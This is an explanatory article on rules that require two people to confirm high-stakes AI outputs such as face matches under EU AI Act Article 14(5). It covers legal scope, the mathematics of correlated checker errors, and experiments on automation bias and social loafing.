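# Requiring two people to confirm high-stakes AI outputs, and whether it works

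## What does a two-person confirmation rule require, and where does it apply to AI?

Under a dual confirmation rule, an organisation may act on an AI system's output only after two people have each confirmed it. From December 2027, European law will require this for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces, voices or gait. Some organisations have tried it without being legally required to. A New Zealand supermarket group, for example, had two staff members check every match in its face recognition trial. The practice is much older than AI. Hospitals have two nurses check a dangerous drug, and banks ask for two signatures on a large payment.

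Suppose a fight breaks out in the stands of a football stadium and cameras record it. The next morning, security staff run the footage through a face recognition system, which matches one of the faces to a named photograph in a database. If the stadium wants to ban the man, dual confirmation requires it to wait until two people have each compared the footage with the photograph and confirmed that both show the same person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list stadium cameras of this kind, searched after an incident, among the systems that the European rules cover.

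A system or an examiner may name the wrong person by making a false match, which is a claim that two samples come from one person when they do not. The two checkers are there to catch these errors. A checker who fails to notice a wrong output has made a miss, and one who rejects a correct output has made a false veto. When both checkers must confirm a name, a wrong one gets through only if both miss it, but a single false veto is enough to reject a correct one. Adding a second checker should therefore reduce the number of innocent people banned and increase the number of guilty people let off.

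Two-person rules with similar wording can differ considerably in how the two people work. In a blind check, the second person does not know what the first decided, while in a primed check, the second person has already seen or heard the first answer. Either kind of check can happen whether the two people work at the same time or separately. If they work at the same time, they can review the output silently on separate screens or discuss it at one desk. If they work an hour apart, whether the second check is blind depends on whether the software hides the first decision or shows it.

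Rules also differ on what happens when the two people disagree. Some let either person veto the output. Others send the case to arbitration, such as a third reader or a discussion, to settle the disagreement. Arbitration approves some correct outputs that a veto would have rejected, but it takes another person's time and can also approve wrong ones.

A second confirmation adds less protection than it seems to if both people fail on the same cases. Checkers have correlated errors when they go wrong together more often than chance would produce. A blurred picture of a man with a common face can easily cause this, and so can the machine's answer, since both checkers start from it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other available information. Working with a colleague can also lead to social loafing, which is reduced individual effort on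 a task when others share responsibility for it. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without an examination that could have led to rejection.

All of these are honest mistakes, which dual confirmation of a face match exists to catch. The two-person rule in nuclear weapons handling, under which no one may be alone with, or act alone on, a critical object or system, exists to stop a lone wrongdoer. Face comparison also suits dual confirmation because a person can do it directly and fairly quickly. Much AI work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check that way, and methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight.

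### The systems that Article 14(5) covers

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee every such system effectively while it is in use. For most of these systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, it doesn't specify how many overseers are needed. Article 14(5) sets a number only for remote biometric identification, which is point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

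Under the European Commission's draft, a system must meet three conditions to count as remote biometric identification. It must be intended to establish who someone is from bodily or behavioural features, such as their face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. It must do this without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. And it must compare the person's data with a reference database. A search for a burglar filmed by a camera on private property counts. Unlocking a phone with a face does not, because the phone only verifies that the holder is who they claim to be. Following a suspect by a red scarf does not count because a scarf is not biometric data. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the chip in their passport counts only if it simultaneously searches a criminal database.

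Biometric identification falls outside the two-person rule when people take part in it consciously, for example by presenting themselves to a sensor. A notice about the cameras is not enough. At a stadium, the rule covers cameras over the stands that are used to identify a fighter after the game, but on the Commission's reading it does not cover a face recognition camera that picks out banned supporters at the entrance, because visitors must step in front of it to get in. A false match there can still get an innocent supporter turned away in front of the queue, and Article 14(5) would not require a second person to confirm the match.

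Some providers may also try to use the exemption in Article 6(3). It lets a provider assess its own system as falling outside the high-risk class if, for example, the system only performs a preparatory task, provided that it documents the assessment and registers the system. The exemption looks narrow here because, under the Commission's draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case cannot count as preparatory, and a system that identifies a person from their face would seem to do that.

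### Two confirmations before any action

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current wording, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 14(3) lets the provider choose whether to build an oversight measure into the product, specify one for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The two-person rule can therefore be built into the software, for example by disabling a "ban" button until two accounts have confirmed, or written as an instruction in the manual.

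Either way, the measure has to ensure that the deployer takes "no action or decision" on the basis of the identification before the confirmations are in. That broad wording covers a ban, a refusal of service and a call to the police. It does not help with missed identifications. If the system overlooks the man who threw the punch, there is no identification to confirm.

The identification must have been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". A guard who clicks "confirm" without comparing the faces has hardly verified the match, so rubber-stamping breaches the rule, though this may be hard to prove. Read literally, the rule requires two confirmations but attaches no consequence to a refusal, although most people would take it to mean that either person can block the action. If a stadium's second guard says no, the wording does not clearly forbid the stadium from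 showing the pictures to other guards until it has two confirmations, though that would be a poor way to honour the rule. Nor does the wording provide for any arbitration that would make a deployer take the refusal seriously.

Article 14(5) requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum score on a face-matching test and no minimum hours of instruction. Training may also help less than the drafters hoped. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, told Andrews that judges are well trained as judges, but there is little research on what improves their handling of AI advice. Authority is the easiest requirement to overlook. A night-shift guard may see that a match is wrong but lack the power to contradict the shift manager.

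### Whether "separately" means blind

Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, explains that the rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes the rule easier to satisfy. The two people may come from one or more entities, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. The requirement should not bring "unnecessary burden or delays", and automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

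A small stadium that cannot spare a second trained guard might benefit from sharing one with another club, or from sending the pictures to an outside examiner who has never met the first checker. Letting the operator count as one of the two checkers is more doubtful, because the operator chose the frame from the footage, started the search and saw the result, and may well have formed a view before verification begins.

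The clearest sign that "separately" may require little is Article 12 of the Act, which requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified the results. Suppose one guard confirms a match, and four seconds later a second guard confirms it with the first guard's tick visible on the screen. The log meets the requirement because it records who confirmed the match and when. It need not record what the second guard had already seen, or whether either guard looked at the faces.

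A court could take a stricter view and reason that a person who leans on a colleague's answer has not verified anything separately, and that an "enhanced" oversight requirement, as the recital describes the rule, must add more than a second approval. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but a deployer who prefers the loose reading can point to the recital's wording on burden and logs. The European rule permits a blind check, in which the second person does not know the first answer, but neither the article nor the recital requires one. Even under the stricter reading, the two people would be independent only of each other, since both would still know that the machine had claimed a match.

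Official guidance does not yet explain what "separately" means. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 concern which systems count as high-risk. The meaning of "separately" belongs in a different set of guidelines, on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which Article 96 assigns to the Commission. In discussing another provision, on AI systems that compare finished decisions with past patterns, the draft says that human review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and that the reviewer should consider the material behind the original decision along with the system's result. Applied to face recognition, this standard would rule out the four-second click, but it would not settle whether the second checker may see the first checker's answer.

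A draft technical standard may be more specific. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards institute's edition of prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents has a part on remote biometric identification, with headings for the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, reviewers' competence and "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The drafters evidently think that independence requires specific mechanisms, but the heading alone doesn't show whether that means hiding the first answer from the second reviewer or just giving each of them a login. The difference could matter more in practice than the Act's wording, because if a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements.

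### The exemption for police and borders

An EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for systems used in policing, border checks, immigration or asylum cases, if that law treats a second confirmation as disproportionate there. Without such a law, the police still need two confirmations. Article 14(5) does not say how to judge what is disproportionate, so member states may well reach different conclusions.

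Recital 73 justifies the exemption only by the "specificities" of these fields, which presumably include the need for speed. A police force looking for an armed man in a railway station, or a border post with one officer on duty at night, may not have a second trained person available. But these fields already use face recognition, and a mistake in them can deprive someone of their liberty. Drawing partly on a 2021 report, *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) listed 16 member states whose police use it to search recorded footage and four more that were expected to follow. The Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects.

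Whether the exemption can apply to a search of stadium footage depends on who is searching and why. The club's own staff need two confirmations if they search the footage to ban someone, but national law may allow just one if the police, or a private firm acting for them, search it to arrest someone. The police do face other limits under the Act. Article 5 prohibits most live face recognition by police in public places. Article 26(10) requires authorisation for certain searches of recorded material and bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search. These rules limit when the police may search and require more than a match before they act against someone, but they don't require a second person to compare the faces.

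### A duty to make overseers aware

Article 14(4)(b), which covers automation bias, requires much less than the two-person rule in Article 14(5). Providers must deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, on the output, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The clause leaves those people to decide whether to act on that awareness, whereas Article 14(5) blocks an action until two people have confirmed the output.

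Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and they find it badly designed. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias when it could regulate the risk itself. They also think the law places the duty on the wrong party. Automation bias arises at the deployer, where the overseers work, and its causes include motivation and how work is organised, as well as product design. Yet the clause binds the provider, who may not know how many alerts a guard handles in a shift. During the drafting of the Act, the European Parliament had pointed to experiments on the problem and called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to overcome it, but the final recital omits the subject.

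Their other objection is that a ban on automation bias would be hard to enforce. To show that automation bias caused a particular decision, an authority would have to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for many decisions no one can establish that. The objection is strong for hiring or credit but weaker for face recognition, where there is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same man, and an employer can slip in pairs with known answers to see who approves everything. Bias is still hard to prove in a single case, because the log entry is the same whether a guard who confirmed a wrong name followed the machine or looked carefully and was fooled by the likeness.

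Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. The draft oversight standard has a heading on testing for this bias, which already goes beyond raising awareness of it. But DIN describes the draft as meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so much of the responsibility stays with providers. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act names, and social loafing is not mentioned. Two guards who must both confirm a match should therefore learn to be wary of the system, but no provision requires anyone to warn them about relying on each other.

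### When the rule starts to apply

Article 14(5) does not bind anyone yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Its preamble gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as the reasons. The consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

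The AI Act will apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but there is no such deadline for private users. According to the law firm Cooley, once a maker has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff, it can keep selling units of the same type and model under the exception as long as the design stays materially the same. A private stadium could therefore buy such a system in 2029 and ban people based on the system's matches without the AI Act requiring a second check.

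## How much can a second checker add, and how do correlated errors reduce it?

If each of two checkers misses 20% of an AI system's wrong outputs, and their misses are independent, 4% of the wrong outputs get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% get past and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs probably fall between these two cases, even if the checkers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

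The 4% comes from multiplying the two miss rates, and engineers have long justified backup systems the same way. As Downer explains in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), if one component has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, two of them should have only a 0.00000001 chance of both failing. This is true only if they fail independently. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical guidance computers, one as a backup, on its first flight in 1996. Both shut down because the software produced a number too large for the system to handle. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into the flight and broke up.

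### The chance that both checkers miss an error

Let m be the share of wrong outputs that each person misses, and r the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, knowing that the first person missed an error doesn't help predict whether the second did, and when r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors.

One way to picture the correlation is that, for a share r of the wrong outputs, the second person simply repeats the first person's result, and for the rest judges afresh. In the repeated share, both miss with probability m. In the rest, both miss with probability m². Adding the two parts gives the chance that a wrong output passes both checkers:

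r·m + (1 − r)·m² = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The formula holds for any two people with the same miss rate, m, even if the correlation doesn't come from copying. The probability that both miss an error is m² when their results are independent, and a correlation of r adds r times the variance of each result, m(1 − m).

Suppose the stadium's face recognition system makes 100 false matches and each guard misses 20 of them. Then m² is 4% and m(1 − m) is 16%. Both guards miss 4 of the false matches if r = 0, 12 if r = 0.5, and 20 if r = 1. The second guard therefore catches 16, 8 or none of the 20 that the first missed, so r is the fraction of an independent second guard's benefit that the pair loses.

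A small correlation between two checkers' misses raises their joint miss rate most, relative to the product of their individual miss rates, when both checkers are good. If each misses 20% of errors, a correlation of 0.05 raises the share that both miss only from 4% to 4.8%. If each misses 1%, the same correlation raises that share from 0.01% to about 0.06%, a sixfold increase.

The formula also assumes that m, each guard's miss rate, is fixed, but social loafing may raise it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) found in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people checked an automated system less often when they believed a partner was checking it too. At r = 0.5, if each guard's miss rate rose from 20% to about 31%, two guards would miss as many errors as one guard with a 20% miss rate.

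### What a veto costs

If each guard vetoes 5% of correct matches, independently of the other, both guards confirm 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them. The rule stops the other 9.75%, nearly twice as many as one guard would.

If the guards tend to reject the same correct matches, the share of correct matches they stop falls back towards 5%, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is about 7.4%. Two people who think alike therefore stop fewer correct matches than two who judge independently, but they also catch fewer errors.

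The value of a second guard depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 matches are false and the guards' errors are independent, the second guard stops another 16 false matches, but also about 43 more correct ones. If only 10 are false, the second guard stops one or two more false matches and 47 more correct ones. A football club might accept this, since wrongly rejecting a correct match only lets a guilty man back into the stadium. A hospital whose AI warns of sepsis probably would not, because rejecting a correct warning could kill the patient.

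A veto does the least harm where stopping is safe, as on a railway, where a false alarm makes a train late. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed.

A third checker who arbitrates only when the first two disagree changes the balance between missed errors and wrongful vetoes again. The figures below assume that each person misses 20% of wrong outputs and wrongly vetoes 5% of correct ones, and that all errors are independent.

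| Rule | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| Two checkers, either can veto | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two checkers, a third decides disagreements | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Arbitration approves fewer wrong outputs and rejects fewer correct ones than a single checker does. But it approves more than twice as many wrong outputs as a veto does, and the third person has to review about a third of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the correct ones.

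### Why checkers who never communicate still fail together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This method, called N-version programming, relied on the assumption that people who work independently make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why their mistakes need not be independent.

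Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on it. If an input has a difficulty of 0.6, two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability 0.36. To get the overall chance that both fail, one squares the difficulty of each input and takes the average. This is larger than the square of the average difficulty whenever difficulty varies:

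chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Even programs that rarely fail may not fail independently, since they can all fail on the same few inputs.

They illustrate the point with two coins. Someone picks one of two conditions at random and tosses both coins in it. In one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the other 60%. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying these rates gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true figure is 26%, because the same condition affects both coins even though neither coin affects the other.

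With people checking an AI, the gap could be much larger. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. Each person misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. The first checker therefore misses 90 easy errors and 90 hard ones, or 18% of the total. Multiplying 18% by 18% predicts that 3.2% of the errors will get past both people. But of the 180 errors the first checker missed, the second misses 9 easy ones and 81 hard ones, so 9% of the original errors get past both people, and nine in ten of those are hard. In the earlier formula, r is about 0.39.

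Neither person in this example has seen the other's answer. A blind check removes one source of correlated errors, but it doesn't make lookalikes easier to tell apart.

Adding more people of the same kind doesn't help much either. If a third person also had to confirm, 7.4% of the errors would still get through. With ten people, 3.5% would, which is more than two people would let through if their errors were independent.

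Arbitration does worse than a veto on the hard cases. When each person is wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 97% of the time, and the third person is more likely to overrule the one who noticed the problem than to support them. Across all the errors in the example, arbitration would let 12.2% through. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in voting software. Adding voters makes a wrong result more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail.

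In one of their examples, five versions would bring the chance of a system failure below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it takes seventeen. That number is only an illustration, because they had little evidence of how difficulty was distributed and had to assume it. The mathematics shows that errors will be correlated if difficulty varies, but not how much it varies in any real task.

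### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson measured correlated errors in real software by having 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and each got a different set so that a common test would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

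Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Joint failures of pairs are a better comparison with dual confirmation than these totals, and they can be calculated from the published counts. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. An average pair failed together on about 13, but if their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Counting only joint failures therefore removed about 98% of the failures, but joint failures were still more than 30 times as common as independence would predict. Because the individual failure rates were so low, a correlation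 of about 0.02 is enough to produce that gap.

A careful person could easily make some of the shared mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Similar training does not seem to explain the shared mistakes, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed each appeared in programs from both universities. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that ordinary testing might remove the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones.

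Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them as saying that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, who were defending their own work, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that nobody had data showing that stricter methods reduce shared failures. Their best evidence is a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, even though it used methods close to those the critics recommended and involved one of the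 critics, John Kelly.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had counted too much as failure. If two programs go wrong in different ways, their answers disagree and the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. Joseph's objection is reasonable for software with many possible outputs, but it applies poorly to dual confirmation, because two people who wrongly confirm a face match give the same answer even if one overlooked the ears and the other the chin.

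Knight and Leveson said that their result applied to one small program and that using multiple versions might bring a smaller gain than theory predicted, rather than no gain. A recent repeat of the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports that view. It gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 usable programs, written in three programming languages with tools from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

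Letting three of these programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, nearly as many as any group that shared the circle mistake would. Voting overrode the errors of the occasional very bad program, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

### Dependence levels for human checkers

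Nuclear engineers have had to quantify the same problem for people, for instance when one operator sets a valve and another checks it. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains the standard method. The method treats dependence between two human tasks as a continuum but simplifies it to five levels, from zero to complete. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing at a task after failing at the previous one.

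The table gives the formulas in the form analysts commonly use, where m is the chance that the second checker would miss an error if the two checkers were independent. It then applies them to two checkers who each miss 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Result for m = 10% | Errors that pass both | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 10% | 1% | 0 |
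| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1 |

The last column is included because these formulas follow from the joint-miss formula. Dividing that formula, m² + r·m(1 − m), by m gives m + r(1 − m), the chance that the second person misses an error that the first missed. Setting r to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 gives the five levels exactly.

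Moving from moderate to high dependence more than doubles the number of errors that pass both people, and there is no level in between. It is also easy to choose the wrong level. In the example of easy and hard errors, people who never met had an r of 0.39, close to the high level, but an analyst might rate two guards as having low dependence, with an r of 0.05, because they sit in separate rooms and never see each other's answers. To choose well, the analyst needs to know about the errors as well as how the guards are separated.

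The problem is still open after more than four decades. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, call dependence among human actions a critical source of uncertainty and note that traditional methods usually rely on preset levels or multipliers. Under newer NRC guidance, analysts first identify how one failure could be related to the next, then model how the first failure changes the situation in which the second person acts, so they at least have to give a reason for the number. But the formulas come from the nuclear industry, and an organisation that uses AI would need its own records to find out which level of dependence applies to its checkers.

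### Checkers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one population, so that an input which was hard for one was hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two teams use different methods, each method can have its own hard cases, and the chance of joint failure becomes:

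chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and zero if the difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller concluded that diverse methods reduce joint failures and that negative covariance is possible in theory.

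At the stadium, one guard could compare the faces while the other checks only the ticket records, to see whether the named man's season ticket was used that day and at which gate. Suppose, as before, that the first guard misses 10% of the easy false matches and 90% of the hard ones, the lookalikes, which is 18% overall. If the second guard also compares faces, with the same miss rates, 9% of false matches get past both guards. If the second guard checks ticket records instead and also misses 18%, but misses lookalikes no more often than other false matches, 3.2% get past both. If that guard misses only 10% of the lookalikes and 18.9% of the rest, which is still 18% overall, 2.6% get past both.

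The second guard does not have to be as good as the first. One who missed half of the lookalikes and half of the other false matches would leave 9% undetected after both checks, the same as a second face-comparer who missed only 18%. An organisation that picks its two best face-comparers may therefore miss more false matches than if the second person checked in a different way. Article 14(5) does not require the two people to use different methods or evidence.

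It is hard to know in advance whether two methods are different enough to avoid the same errors. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, coding agents from different companies wrote programs in different languages, yet many cross-language pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using instruments that depend on different information seems better, as when aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, but Downer points out that separate inputs are often related and that one event, such as strong buffeting, can disturb several instruments at once. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability to some degree but no agreement on how much.

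Checkers who use different methods also make different false vetoes. The guard with the ticket records will reject a correct match if the man came in on a friend's ticket, however clearly the camera caught his face. If one guard's veto is final, the man is let off. If the club uses arbitration instead, the third person can at least see that the guards disagreed because they looked at different evidence.

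## Do people check a machine less carefully when someone else is checking too?

People usually check a machine less carefully when someone else is checking too. In a simulated control room, people who believed a partner was watching the same automated system checked it about a quarter less often than people working alone. The effect is smaller or absent when the second person makes a blind check, or when people expect feedback on their own performance. Most of the evidence comes from students in sessions of about an hour, and only some of the newer experiments involve AI advice.

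### One student or two at the controls

Automation bias can lead to omission errors and commission errors, as described in *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem because the machine did not announce it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Dual confirmation can catch only commission errors, such as when a guard confirms a false match because the system proposed it.

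Skitka tested whether automation itself causes such lapses by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They steered while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although Skitka had told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.

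Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, and a co-pilot helped watch the instruments. Participants again had six chances to make each kind of error, and averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. In the version of the study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and solo performers were equally likely to err.

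With 48 pairs and 48 solo students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as independent checkers would bring. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two people who miss events independently should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. By the same reasoning, commission errors should fall from 3.25 to about 1.8.

The co-pilots had little chance to prevent errors, though. Each had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot could prevent an error only by speaking up. A dual confirmation rule would have blocked the button until both had agreed. Because Skitka counted errors and not glances at the gauges, we can't tell from the result whether the co-pilots checked less carefully, were busy with the multiplication, or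 noticed the problem and kept quiet.

The same experiment also tested training and reminders to verify. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions. Students who were only told that they must verify every instruction made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. The training result gives some support to the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. But the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce their omission errors.

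In 2001, Kathleen Mosier, one of Skitka's co-authors, and three colleagues published a parallel study of professional pilots flying in two-person crews in a NASA simulator. Automation bias persisted in these crews. According to Skitka, the study had no control group of pilots flying alone, so it doesn't show how much the second pilot helped.

### How much two people check between them

Cymek and colleagues measured effort by counting each person's checks. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, spent 48 minutes in the simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click open two readings. Participants also had to do mental arithmetic and change the coolant in another part of the plant during the same period. Some worked alone, while others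 met a partner, sat across a partition from them and learned that only the pair's joint result would count.

The first three rows of the table are their results. The last two apply the joint-miss formula with a correlation of zero.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 |
| A pair, counting a check by either partner | 125 |
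| Two people as diligent as the solo workers, checking independently | 137 |
| Two people as diligent as the actual partners, checking independently | 119 |

Together, the partners checked slightly more than 119 diagnoses, so they were not skipping the same ones. They fell short of 137 entirely because they put in less effort.

Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person did not make the system more reliable, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. But the experiment had only 36 people, which means nine pairs if half of them worked in pairs, and a sample that small could easily miss a real benefit. If we take the figures at face value, the number of unchecked diagnoses fell from 32 to 19. Two independent and equally diligent people would have left 7 unchecked, so the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain.

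However, the pairs were clearly ahead only in the first two of twelve blocks of trials. After that, the solo workers checked a little more and the partners a little less, until the pairs' advantage had almost gone. Nobody knows whether this trend would continue over an eight-hour shift.

The automated system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the results show how much people checked, but not whether they would have caught an error. Other experiments from the same Berlin laboratory included failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people on a similar task and found that those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Domeinski and others (2007) had also found that people with a partner checked less. Neither experiment compared how well a pair did together with how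 well one person did alone.

Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), compared people working alone with people working with a partner in two experiments. Those who had a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the two partners' combined result was no better than one person's.

Whether a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well people check alone. If the partners' misses are independent and someone working alone finds 60% of failures, each partner finds 45% and the pair finds 70%. If a solo worker finds 95%, each partner finds 71% and the pair finds only 92%. The break-even point is a solo rate of about 89%. Loafing does the most damage when checkers are already excellent, and adding a second one can then mean fewer failures are caught.

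### Why a partner reduces effort

Social loafing also occurs in tasks other than checking machines. People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly when others do it with them. It affects attention too. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

In the psychologists Karau and Williams's explanation of loafing, people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they think their own work will help produce a result they value. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) reviews the conditions that make loafing more likely. People ease off when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their contribution duplicates someone else's, and when they believe their partner is good at the job.

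Two guards checking the same face match could easily meet all of these conditions. Either guard can stop a false match by refusing to confirm it, so each may rely on a careful colleague to catch it.

Working with someone else can also make people work harder. Some people try to outperform a colleague, and others compensate for a weak one. Cymek describes a study in which second inspectors searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks. Some had been told that the first inspector was highly experienced, but they could see that this person had found only 66% of the cracks. They did no worse than inspectors who hadn't been told this. In another study, second readers of a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reader had been very reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. A club that pairs a new guard with the guard who is best at comparing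 faces may therefore get less effort from the new guard than it expects.

Automation bias has a similar source. When a machine is nearly always right, checking it rarely finds an error, so people learn to check less. They may also come to treat the machine as a colleague. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds. Cymek and others studied the same tendency in *Lean back or lean in?*, where, Gizmodo reported, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. If people do treat the machine as a colleague, a single guard reviewing an AI's match is already sharing the work, and adding a second guard makes a team of three.

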